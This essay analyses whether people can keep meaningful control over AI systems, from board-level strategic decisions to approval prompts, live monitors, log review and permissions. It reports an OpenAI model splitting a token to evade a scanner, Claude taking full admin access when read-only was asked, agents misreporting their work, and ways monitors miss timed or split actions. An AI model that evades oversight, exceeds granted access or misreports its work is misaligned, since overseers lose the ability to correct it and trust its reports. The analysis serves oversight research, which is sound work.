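It is hard to say how little a company would lose by keeping strategic decisions with people. Suppose a company whose directors make the final choice grows one percentage point a year more slowly than a rival that leaves the choice to its AI. After twenty years the rival would be ahead by about 20%, which investors may consider significant. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman suggests that AI-run companies could operate a lot faster than human-run ones, because AIs decide faster and are easier to manage, and that the same might apply to militaries and governments. Drexler could reply that most of this speed comes from tactical decisions, which both companies would have automated, so the rival's advantage would come only from the few strategic ones. That reply seems fair as long as there really are few strategic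 decisions.

### Fast responses inside a slow strategy

Some decisions are both urgent and high-stakes, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Drexler argues that people can deliberate in advance, taking their time to choose a strategy that allows a fast response. American planners, for example, have revised the country's nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike.

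When people approve a strategy in advance, they decide before anyone knows the exact circumstances in which the response will happen. Much of the power then lies with the person or machine that judges whether the conditions for a response have been met. Suppose a warning system assesses 1,000 ambiguous signals a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking each one for an attack. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 10% (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). The people who approved the strategy accepted that risk, even if nobody calculated it.

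The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised a related problem long before Drexler. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) expected that people might use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could achieve a winning score while sacrificing national survival. People would have chosen the strategy in advance, as Drexler recommends, but made a mistake in the scoring rules.

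Drexler also expects that surprises calling for a superhumanly fast change of strategy will be rare, particularly if leaders have had excellent advice beforehand. If one comes, he suggests, a leader could scan a menu of good options and make a quick "gut choice", or the approved strategy could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. Both suggestions keep a person formally in charge but reduce what she contributes. A random pick would do about as well as her instinct if every option on the menu is excellent, and she may miss a disastrous option if she only has time for a quick look.

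Surprises may also become more common. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a board that revises its strategy every five years would face fifty years' worth of change between revisions. This is a forecast, and faster technological progress wouldn't necessarily bring any one company proportionally more decisions. Still, Drexler's premise that strategy can wait fits the present pace of events better than the forecast one.

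### A board chooses among three plans

Suppose the board of the software company has to decide what to do with its data-processing business over the next five years. It asks an AI adviser for options, and the adviser returns three plans with its own predictions.

| Plan | Predicted yearly profit after five years | Predicted chance of a serious loss |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the present program | $10 million | 2% |
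| Move every customer to a new platform that AI agents run | $16 million | 5% |
| Borrow heavily and buy a competitor | $20 million | 12% |

The directors spend an afternoon discussing the plans and choose the new platform. On Drexler's account, they have kept strategic control because they had time, they understood the trade-off between profit and risk, and nobody pressed them to choose as they did.

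However, the adviser chose which plans the directors saw. It left out a fourth plan, in which agents run the new platform but the company keeps enough engineers to take over from them. That plan might earn $13 million with a 3% chance of a serious loss, and some directors would have preferred it. The adviser's choice of the other two plans also made the platform plan look like a sensible compromise. If the adviser had offered something more cautious instead of the purchase of the competitor, the platform plan would have been the boldest in the table.

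Drexler suggests judging the options by Pareto criteria. A plan passes if no available alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This avoids combining profit, risk and the directors' other concerns into a single score, and it would stop the adviser from padding the list with plainly inferior plans. But it doesn't determine which good plans reach the board. If forty plans pass the test, the adviser can choose from 9,880 different sets of three and present any of them without saying anything false.

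The adviser also predicted the consequences, and the directors would struggle to check its figures. Suppose the platform's true chance of a serious loss is 15%, not the 5% in the table. If the company adopts the plan and nothing goes wrong, the directors learn almost nothing, because that was the likely outcome either way. If the adviser understated the risk by the same amount in ten independent decisions, the chance of no serious loss would still be about 20% (0.85^10), compared with 60% if its predictions were right (0.95^10). Ten good outcomes would therefore be only weak evidence that the predictions are accurate, and a board might need a decade or more to collect them.

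Strategic decisions are slow, so the board has more time to think about each one than an engineer has to approve an edit. But the board also has far fewer results to learn from, a drawback that Drexler's argument omits. The engineer may see a bad edit fail a test that same afternoon.

The directors could still notice many problems, such as a large customer's contract that forbids the move or a cost estimate that contradicts last year's accounts. A concrete proposal can also help people work out what they want. Understanding AI gives the example of a chief executive who sees the blueprint for a new factory and realises that she forgot to include something. The board's choice is most valuable when it draws on knowledge like this, which the adviser may lack.

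The directors probably can't detect a missing plan that none of them would have thought of, or a prediction that is plausible but wrong. They could ask a second AI for its own plans before showing it the first three. Drexler relies on AI systems to examine one another's proposals, and he thinks deceptive collusion between them would require peculiar and fragile conditions. Even if he is right, two AIs trained on similar data could leave out the same plan without colluding.

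### Advice that need not persuade

An adviser that favours one plan could distort the predictions to get it chosen, and a very capable adviser could do so convincingly. Drexler replies that this depends on what developers optimise the adviser for. They could reward it for the results that follow from giving its advice, or for the results that would follow if the client accepted the advice.

Let *p* be the probability that the board accepts a plan, *V* the value of the outcome if it does, and *W* the value if it doesn't. An adviser that maximises results tries to raise the expected value

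*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *W* is 40, and an honest presentation gives the plan a 50% chance of acceptance. The expected value is then 70. If a misleading presentation raises the chance to 90%, the expected value becomes 94, so the adviser gains by misleading the board even when the plan is good.

An adviser that optimises for results, assuming its advice is accepted, tries to raise only *V*. Both presentations then score 100, and the adviser gains nothing from the misleading one. As Drexler puts it, the expected outcome given an action doesn't depend on the probability of that action. He concludes that an adviser can give optimal advice with no incentive to manipulate the client.

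The algebra works if the presentation affects the outcome only through the board's decision to accept or reject the plan. But directors who have heard an inflated account of the platform might also give it more money and their best managers, which could make it more successful. *V* would then depend on the presentation, and there would again be some reason to exaggerate. Developers would have to score plans in a way that excludes this effect, for instance by fixing in advance how much money and effort the board will commit.

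Developers also have to train an adviser that follows the objective they intended. Companies' records show only what happened after the choices they made, so developers would need reliable estimates of how other plans would have turned out. Client ratings are easier to collect, but they tend to reflect how much clients like a plan.

Drexler concedes that developers who measure success by demand will have an incentive to produce advice that appeals to clients. He expects such advice to be harmful in many cases, just as attention-grabbing news is often false. A board that wants neutral advice would therefore need some way to find out how the developer trained the adviser. Neutral advice can also be bad. Drexler notes that avoiding a plan that meets the stated objective in some perverse way depends on the quality of the options and their assessment, and removing the incentive to manipulate doesn't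 improve either.

Drexler reasons about directors' incentives but doesn't measure whether they would turn down bad advice. Counting how often boards follow an AI's recommendation wouldn't settle this, because it is sensible to follow good advice nearly every time. A more useful experiment would give experienced directors several sets of plans, some sound and some with a serious flaw or a missing option, and compare how often they refused each kind.

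Directors may also have personal reasons not to reject the adviser's preferred plan. They can blame the adviser if the plan loses money, but shareholders will want an explanation if the company loses money after they reject it. Drexler acknowledges that leaders may lose their authority when more powerful people stop trusting them, and shareholders have that power over directors. Competition could therefore discourage directors from using their authority even if no one takes it away.

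### Fast machines and slow supervisors

Wiener's main argument was that a machine can escape its operators' control by acting much faster than they can understand what it is doing, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. He wrote that a car may hit the wall before its driver reacts. In the same way, the operators' criticism of a machine may come long after it could have helped.

Drexler's division of labour partly answers this, since people who have set the strategy beforehand needn't react to each move. Wiener, though, didn't think people could count on keeping control of strategy. His example was a machine that played checkers. Between games it reviewed the record of past play and adjusted the weight it gave to various features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener reported that people who played against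 such machines found originality in both their tactics and the detailed weighting of their strategy. The machine didn't need to revise its policy quickly, because it could stop playing while it did so.

Wiener also described two levels of decision above tactics and strategy. The first concerns the general considerations that should determine a strategy, and the second concerns how much of the past is still relevant. Each level requires studying much more of the past than the one below it. Wiener thought that the human brain would remain better than any machine at some level for a long time, but that this level might "shift upwards and upwards".

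If Wiener was right about the shift, people who kept only the work they did best would eventually have to give up strategy and move to the level above. Drexler instead wants people to keep strategic choices even where machines are better at them, because nobody can yet be confident that a machine would choose in line with human preferences. That reason may well remain good after machines have become better strategists, but it concerns trust, so a record of successful advice would gradually weaken it.

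People who keep strategic decisions need timely information as well as enough time to decide. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months was ample time to make that decision, but the owner lacked the information that would have shown him he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

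The board could end up like this owner. Once agents run the platform, the directors learn how it is doing mainly from the agents' reports. They can still stop it but may not know when they should. Wiener also recalled the clever Greek slave in ancient Rome who must often have dominated his less intelligent master. The slave presumably had a large influence on which orders the master thought worth giving.

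### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technology, thinks the gap will eventually become too wide for human authority to mean much. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) defines meaningful human control as the ability to comprehend a system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

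The board clearly has one of the five, the power to override, since it can reject all three plans. It can modify goals to the extent that it writes the adviser's instructions. It comprehends the plans but perhaps not how the adviser arrived at them. The boundaries depend on what else the company lets the adviser and the agents do. The directors can shut down the platform on its first day, but five years later the company may have no engineers left who could serve its customers without it. Drexler's argument mostly concerns the power to choose and override, and a board could keep that while the other four weakened.

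Aguirre illustrates the problem with a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. An hour's briefing takes up more than a working week of the company's time, and a company year passes in about seven of her days. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, finds the analogy quite persuasive. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that the company develops well-meaning ways to "route around" its chief executive, because she is so slow and so rarely available that its work would otherwise have to wait for her.

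The figures alone don't rule out Drexler's division. If the company needs one strategic decision a year, she has about seven days to make it, which is longer than many boards spend. But she must also use those days to catch up on the whole year, so she depends on summaries even more than the auditor who must decide on withdrawal. Her staff also face many questions that aren't clearly strategic or tactical. Sending her one holds up the work for days, so they have a strong reason to call it tactical and answer it themselves.

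Aguirre similarly argues that even if a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, shared its overseers' goals perfectly, the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control either impossible or meaningless. He also argues that control is adversarial, so people would be trying to constrain something better at strategy than they are, and that commercial races and economic pressure to delegate undermine control. His point about delegation directly contradicts Drexler.

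An analogy can't establish how strong that pressure will be. A company of people has its own ambitions and departments, whereas Drexler's adviser answers a question and stops. Aguirre's conclusion is about superintelligence developed on the current path. He grants that people might in theory be able to control superintelligence by building formally verified systems and expanding their capabilities gradually. On his site Keep The Future Human, he recommends composite systems in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways people can monitor and understand. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* likewise proposes structured workflows without autonomous agents pursuing their own agendas, though he and Aguirre disagree more about what competition will lead people to build.

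### Many small delegations

Leaders may hand over strategic control without ever facing it as a single choice, though Drexler's argument treats the transfer as something they would recognise and refuse. Suppose a board reserves 100 kinds of decision for itself, and each year it delegates 5% of those remaining because waiting for a meeting takes too long. After twenty years it would still make about 36 of them. Each delegation may have been sensible, and no one would have proposed that the board give up strategy.

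*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) mentions in one sentence that companies and governments might gradually cede control to AI for the sake of efficiency and competitiveness. Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. People's influence comes partly from explicit powers such as voting and consumer choice, and partly from the fact that these systems need people to work in them. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and that reason weakens if machines do the work.

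On this view, losses in one area can also speed up losses in another. For example, companies that depend less on workers may use their money to influence politics, and the resulting laws may make it easier to replace more workers. A board can't prevent this by keeping its own authority. Even if it chooses every plan carefully, its decisions and those of thousands of other boards may together reduce the influence of people who sit on none of them.

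The size of this risk is uncertain, and AI systems could do a lot of work without people losing control of the results. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks separately whether this would disempower humans. The board's risk of losing control depends largely on whether it can take back a decision it has delegated. To do that, directors need to know which decisions they have delegated, and staff need to still be able to do the work or at least judge it. The fourth plan, which never reached the board, would have kept such staff.

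Drexler notes that people can adopt a long-term strategy without committing to it for the long term, because they can revise it as circumstances change. The board could likewise give each delegated power an end date, after which the decision returns to the directors unless they vote to renew the delegation. The directors would also have to take some decisions back from time to time, even when this costs money, to find out whether the company can still manage without the agents. A competitor that skipped these exercises would save money each year, but it might struggle when it needed to take a decision back.

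## What can checks on individual actions guarantee?

A check on individual actions prevents harm only if it covers the bad action, identifies it as bad and takes effect in time. People can meet those conditions for a short list of well-defined actions, such as deleting a database. For everything else an agent does, checks can only lower the chance of harm, and recent measurements suggest that human approval often lowers it very little.

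The software company has four ways to check what its agent does.

| Control | What it must see | How fast it must act | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The proposed action, with enough context to foresee its effects | No fixed deadline, because the agent waits | To refuse, and to have the refusal hold |
| Live monitoring | Actions as they happen, and what they add up to | Before the agent completes the harm | To halt a run without asking anyone first |
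| Later review of logs | A complete and accurate record | Before the damage becomes permanent or happens again | To undo work and change the agent's instructions or access |
| Narrow permissions | Who is asking, and for which operation | At once, by program | To set the limits and turn down requests for more |

Permissions that outlast a run are strategic controls under the definitions above. They also matter here because a program enforces them on every action, and because people often widen them to have fewer actions to approve.

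The authority to intervene isn't enough for effective oversight. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, take four requirements for a human overseer from earlier research. She must understand the system and the effects of her interventions well enough, and have the power to change what the system does. She must also have control over herself, which exhaustion or a threat could take away, and want to do the job properly. The engineer's right to refuse requests gives her only the power. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

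Adding an overseer also gives attackers a new target. Ditz and colleagues mention bribery, coercion and disgruntled employees, along with ordinary attacks on the software an overseer relies on. If somebody can change what the approval screen shows, the engineer may approve one command while the agent runs another.

### Too many actions for the reviewers

Oversight scarcity means having too little reviewing capacity to check every action. Suppose the agent makes 400 edits a day and the engineer needs ten minutes to read each one properly. In an eight-hour day she can read 48, or 12%. The company would need more than eight engineers to read them all, which would cancel much of the benefit of using the agent.

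Let *q* be the share of actions that somebody reviews, *d* the probability that a reviewer recognises a bad action when she sees one, and *k* the number of bad actions the harm requires. Each bad action then has a probability *qd* of being caught and 1 − *qd* of getting through. If the checks are independent, the chance that none of the *k* actions is caught is

(1 − *qd*)^*k*.

For a harm that takes three bad actions, the results vary enormously.

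| Share reviewed (*q*) | Chance of recognising a bad action (*d*) | Chance that all three get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 51% |

Coverage and attention count equally, because only their product enters the formula. The engineer who reads 48 edits carefully, with *d* at 0.9, has a *qd* of about 0.11. If she instead skims all 400, at 72 seconds each, she does better as long as she recognises more than about 11% of the bad ones. A company that reports "100% human review" therefore also needs to report what share of bad edits its reviewers recognise.

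Spot checks work best against harms that take many steps. With 10% of actions reviewed and *d* at 0.9, a harm that needs thirty bad actions escapes detection about 6% of the time, compared with 91% for a harm that needs only one. This assumes that each step is recognisably bad. If the steps are small, each may look innocent, in which case *d* is close to zero and the number of steps hardly helps.

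Reviewers don't have to choose actions at random. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes five criteria for deciding how much freedom to give an AI: how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse them, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to an adversary. Concentrating on irreversible actions could save reviewers much of their work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to classify nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers of its public programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the 400 edits, the engineer would have about three a day to read and could spend an hour on each.

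Sorting is the weak point, because if a person or program wrongly classifies an action as harmless, *q* for that action is zero, however good the reviewer is. Irreversible harm can also start with reversible steps. For example, the agent could copy a customer file to a shared folder, a step anyone can undo, an hour before an automatic process publishes the folder.

### What people do with approval requests

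Prior approval avoids the problem of speed because the agent waits. It can also support a narrow guarantee that no listed action will happen without someone's agreement, provided the software really blocks the action until then. Whether the agreement protects anyone depends on *d*, and until recently there was little evidence about *d* for people who approve an agent's actions all day.

Much of the new evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default to approve each action. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users switched off manual approval completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. On the public interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls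 and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none.

Users who kept the approval prompts approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that an attentive user would also approve, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which is more telling. People seem to engage more with a few decisions about the direction of the work than with a long series of commands, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

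Measuring *d* directly requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

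With these values, the chance that three bad actions all get past a person who reviews everything is 57% early in a session (0.83^3) and 86% later on (0.95^3). At the study's average of 13.6%, the engineer in the skimming example would catch only slightly more bad edits than if she read one edit in eight with care.

The 13.6% figure may not hold for every reviewer. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so a careless approval couldn't damage their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the command was meant to be obvious. Anthropic also ran the experiment to support replacing most approval prompts in its product with an automated classifier that blocks risky actions. The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

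Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because another model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

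### Stopping a run in time

Approval comes before an action, but a live monitor has to respond after the action starts and before the harm is complete. Oversight latency is the delay between an action and the overseer's response to it. Suppose the harm takes three bad actions, 20 seconds apart, and the monitor sees every action and recognises 90% of the bad ones. The damage happens with the third action, so the monitor has to catch the first and respond within 40 seconds, or catch the second and respond within 20.

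| Delay before the response | Bad actions it can catch in time | Chance that the harm goes through |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the agent waits for approval | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 1% |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 10% |
| More than 40 seconds | 0 | 100% |

In the bottom row, the monitor still detects at least one of the three actions 99.9% of the time. A monitor can therefore have a high detection rate and prevent nothing. A company that publishes only the detection rate leaves out the prevention rate, which is probably what its customers care about.

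An automatic halt removes most of the delay but interrupts good work. If one in 10,000 actions is bad and the monitor flags 1% of the good ones, an agent that takes 400 actions a day will set off about four false alarms daily, and the monitor will catch a bad action about once every four weeks. Few companies would let the monitor stop the agent each time, so a person reviews the alert first, which brings back the delay.

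OpenAI's rules after a serious incident in July 2026 reflect this compromise. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that automated alerts now page its researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that acts every 20 seconds can take 90 actions in that time. OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. It is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, because an alert achieves little if nobody acts on it. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that one of OpenAI's security tools had raised an alarm two weeks before the incident.

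A monitor also needs to see more than one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so that the whole token never appeared in one place. Checks on individual steps could pass every step in a sequence like this, even though nobody would have approved the result.

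OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause it, after which the user decides whether to continue. In replays of a small set of earlier internal runs, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill in its cloud container. The command timed out before it ran, so rating it low in severity seems to give the safeguards some credit for luck.

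People also monitor live runs. Anthropic's February study found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), while experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users approve less and step in more. That may be right, but experienced users may also have harder tasks that need more input. The reasons for interrupting don't settle which explanation is correct. In 32% of cases, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how many dangerous actions people noticed or missed.

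### Reading the logs afterwards

Reviewers can check logs thoroughly after an agent has acted because they don't have to keep pace with it. A later review can't prevent the actions it covers, but it can limit the damage if people can still undo them. If a reviewer reverses a bad edit a day later, for example, the company may have lost a day's work. Reviews of reversible actions therefore need to happen while the damage is still easy to repair. When an action can't be undone, such as publishing customer records, the review only helps with later runs.

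The record has to be reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends checking an agent's summaries against the raw logs of what it did, because agents sometimes misreport their work or conceal failures. The software company's reviewer would want a log that the agent can't edit, so log review also depends on permissions.

OpenAI has reviewed nearly all the activity of its internal coding agents. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review that miclchen wrote with an AI model, summarises the figures, which OpenAI published in March 2026. A monitoring model read the full record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session's end. Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic went unmonitored. Over five months and tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity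 alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert.

In the formula, *q* was above 0.999 for this traffic, but *d* was unknown. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't confidently estimate how often the monitor missed bad behaviour in ordinary use. The monitor did flag every case that employees had reported independently. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since employees mostly report behaviour that a person can notice, and the monitor might still miss behaviour that people don't notice.

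The 30 minutes also started when the session ended, not when the action happened. If the software company's agent worked in a single four-day session, a bad edit from the first morning would go unreviewed for about four days. According to miclchen, OpenAI planned to add monitoring that could check high-risk actions before they happened, particularly where a single step might do irreversible damage.

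A coverage figure also depends on what the company includes in the total. The traffic that escaped monitoring came mostly from unusual or local set-ups, so it was not a random sample. The figure covered coding agents, while the July incident arose in cybersecurity evaluations on which OpenAI hadn't run these monitors. An overall *q* for the company would have had to include those evaluations, and nobody published one. OpenAI has since started requiring monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training runs and evaluations where its more capable models use tools.

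### When misses come together

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but a reviewer who misses one bad action is often more likely to miss the next. Suppose the engineer recognises 45% of bad actions during the tenth of the week when she is tired or overloaded, and 95% the rest of the time. Her average is still 90% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45). If three bad actions come at separate, random times, she misses all three 0.1% of the time. If they come together at a random point in the week, she misses all three about 1.7% of the time, and nearly all of those misses happen when she is tired or overloaded. If the agent makes its attempts only in those hours, she misses all three about 17% of the time (0.55^3).

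So the same average can describe risks that differ by a factor of more than 100. This matters even if the agent isn't plotting against anyone. An agent that keeps trying after each refusal will eventually send a request when the engineer is distracted, and training that rewards finished tasks could reinforce whatever timing or wording tended to work. A system that deliberately chooses when to act is worse, because it can also look for actions that nobody reviews, where *q* is zero. The average *d* from a test with randomly timed errors then has little bearing on the risk. Reviewers can make such choices harder by sampling unpredictably and taking breaks before they tire. The value of *d* also tends to fall as the capability gap grows, because an overseer can't recognise a fault she doesn't understand.

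Ghanem gives a general form of the problem for software. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that an AI introduces a flaw in situation *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker then misses it. The share of situations in which a flaw escapes is

E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

Multiplying the two average rates leaves out their covariance, which is positive when the situations that cause the AI to make mistakes also cause the checker to miss them. Suppose half of the company's modules are easy and half are hard. On easy ones the agent introduces a flaw 2% of the time and the checker misses 10% of flaws, while on hard ones the rates are 18% and 70%. The averages are 10% and 40%, so multiplying them gives an escape rate of 4%, but flaws actually escape in 6.4% of modules.

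This problem long predates AI. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Sharing a model or training data could make the problem worse. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together, but notes that nobody has yet tested this across the three roles.

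Anthropic's experiment with the testers shows how little a second check can add. The classifier let through only 6 of the 143 commands that people refused, or 4%. Anthropic's counts imply that it let through 110 of the 910 that people approved, or 12%. It was about three times as likely to miss a command if a person had also missed it. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. A reviewer who sees only the few hardest cases might do better than these testers, but if she reads the classifier's verdict first, her judgement is no longer independent of it.

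### How overseeing wears down the overseer

Overseeing an agent can also reduce a person's ability to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", starting from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about its current state, yet people rely on her to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle.

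Approval fatigue and loss of skill run on different timescales. Approval fatigue sets in within hours, when a person who has answered dozens of prompts stops paying close attention to them. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment looks like an example. Loss of skill takes longer. An engineer who lets the agent write all the scheduling code may, after a year, no longer know it well enough to recognise a bad change, and rest won't restore that knowledge. A junior engineer who never wrote such code may not acquire the knowledge at all.

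Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers that suggests how the decline may look in practice. Developers who oversaw coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they leave developers checking the agent's description of its actions instead of the actions themselves.

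The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reviews other people's studies, some of them about essay writing, medical work or older automation. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise a sequence of actions while it is under way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how fast skill declines. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is, if anything, evidence against a decline. Following the same overseers for a year and testing whether they still recognised bad actions would settle the question, but neither source did this.

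Training on approvals can also make the next version of an agent harder to oversee. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, they will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even when a tired user approved them without much thought. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something measured in a deployed agent.

Their remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular work without the AI, and reviews of whole batches of related changes. They also recommend asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's, and assigning oversight to people who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved. The engineer in the example doesn't meet that last condition if her deadline depends on the faster program.

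Planted errors would be especially useful to the company because they measure *d*. If it hides 50 known bad edits among real ones over a month and the engineer catches 40, her *d* for edits of that kind is about 80%, with a plausible range of roughly 67% to 89%. The company could rotate her off the task if the figure drops. The estimate holds only if the planted errors resemble the agent's real ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge the overseers' performance.

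### Narrow permissions

Permissions don't depend on anyone paying attention. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an AI's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, which are its authorisations to use them. For example, the agent's web browser is an affordance, and the company may permit the agent to read documentation with it but not to post anything. The company can also remove affordances that the task doesn't need and limit the rest.

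Stix and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, a long-established rule in computer security that gives a system only the permissions its task requires. The limits on the company's agent follow this rule. If a harm requires three steps and the limits reliably prevent the agent from taking one of them, the probability of that harm is zero, even if the engineer is inattentive. Good reviews of all three steps would still leave some chance of missing the harm.

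This is the strongest guarantee of the four, as long as the software enforces the limit and there is no other way to get the same result. Zhu and Cai explain that limits are easier to enforce when an agent calls a tool through a structured interface. The agent names an operation and supplies its details, so a program can check who is making the request, compare it with the rules and record it. If the agent performs the same operation by clicking through a screen, a program has to work out which operation the clicks perform before it can apply a rule.

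A permission that looks narrow may allow nearly everything. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules for which commands could run without approval. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. The share of users who had written their own rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

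Permissions also don't prevent harm within their limits. An agent that may edit the scheduling code can put a serious fault in it, and a permission check will treat that edit like any other. Useful access often brings this risk. Permissions can keep the agent from reading the company's customer records, but they can't keep it from writing bad code if its job is to write code.

The limits can also change when someone grants a request. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the step. Stix and colleagues expect that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access than they should. The permission system would then revert to an approval step, with all its weaknesses.

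Setting permissions too narrowly can have the same effect. If the agent has to ask the engineer for access forty times a day, by the end of the week she may approve the requests without reading them or grant lasting access to stop them. Stix and colleagues advise weighing the benefits and risks of less human oversight against those of wider permissions. For routine, reversible operations in the agent's own repository, a standing permission may well be safer than a prompt that nobody reads, because it saves the engineer's attention for the password request. If the agent needs access only once, the company can issue a permission that expires at the end of the run, so no one has to remember to withdraw it.

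## What changes when the system outperforms its overseers?

When a system outperforms its overseers, they may fail to foresee a harmful plan, to recognise it while it is under way, or to judge its result. Overseers who fail at one may still manage another. A casual chess player watching a master may not predict his next move or notice the attack he is preparing, but she can recognise checkmate.

At the software company, the administrator who sets the agent's permissions relies mainly on foresight, because he has to block routes to harm before the agent tries them. The engineer on approval duty and the monitor have to recognise a harmful plan as it unfolds. Whoever reads the logs has to judge results, as does a regulator deciding whether the model may stay in service. Because these tasks require different abilities, a wide capability gap can defeat one control and leave another working.

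### Strategies that people can't foresee or recognise

Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle to restricting advanced AI is "superhuman strategies". These are ways of seeking power that people couldn't have come up with, or couldn't recognise as a problem while an AI was using them, or both. People can't be sure that their permissions block a strategy they couldn't have come up with, and reviewing every action won't help if they can't recognise the problem.

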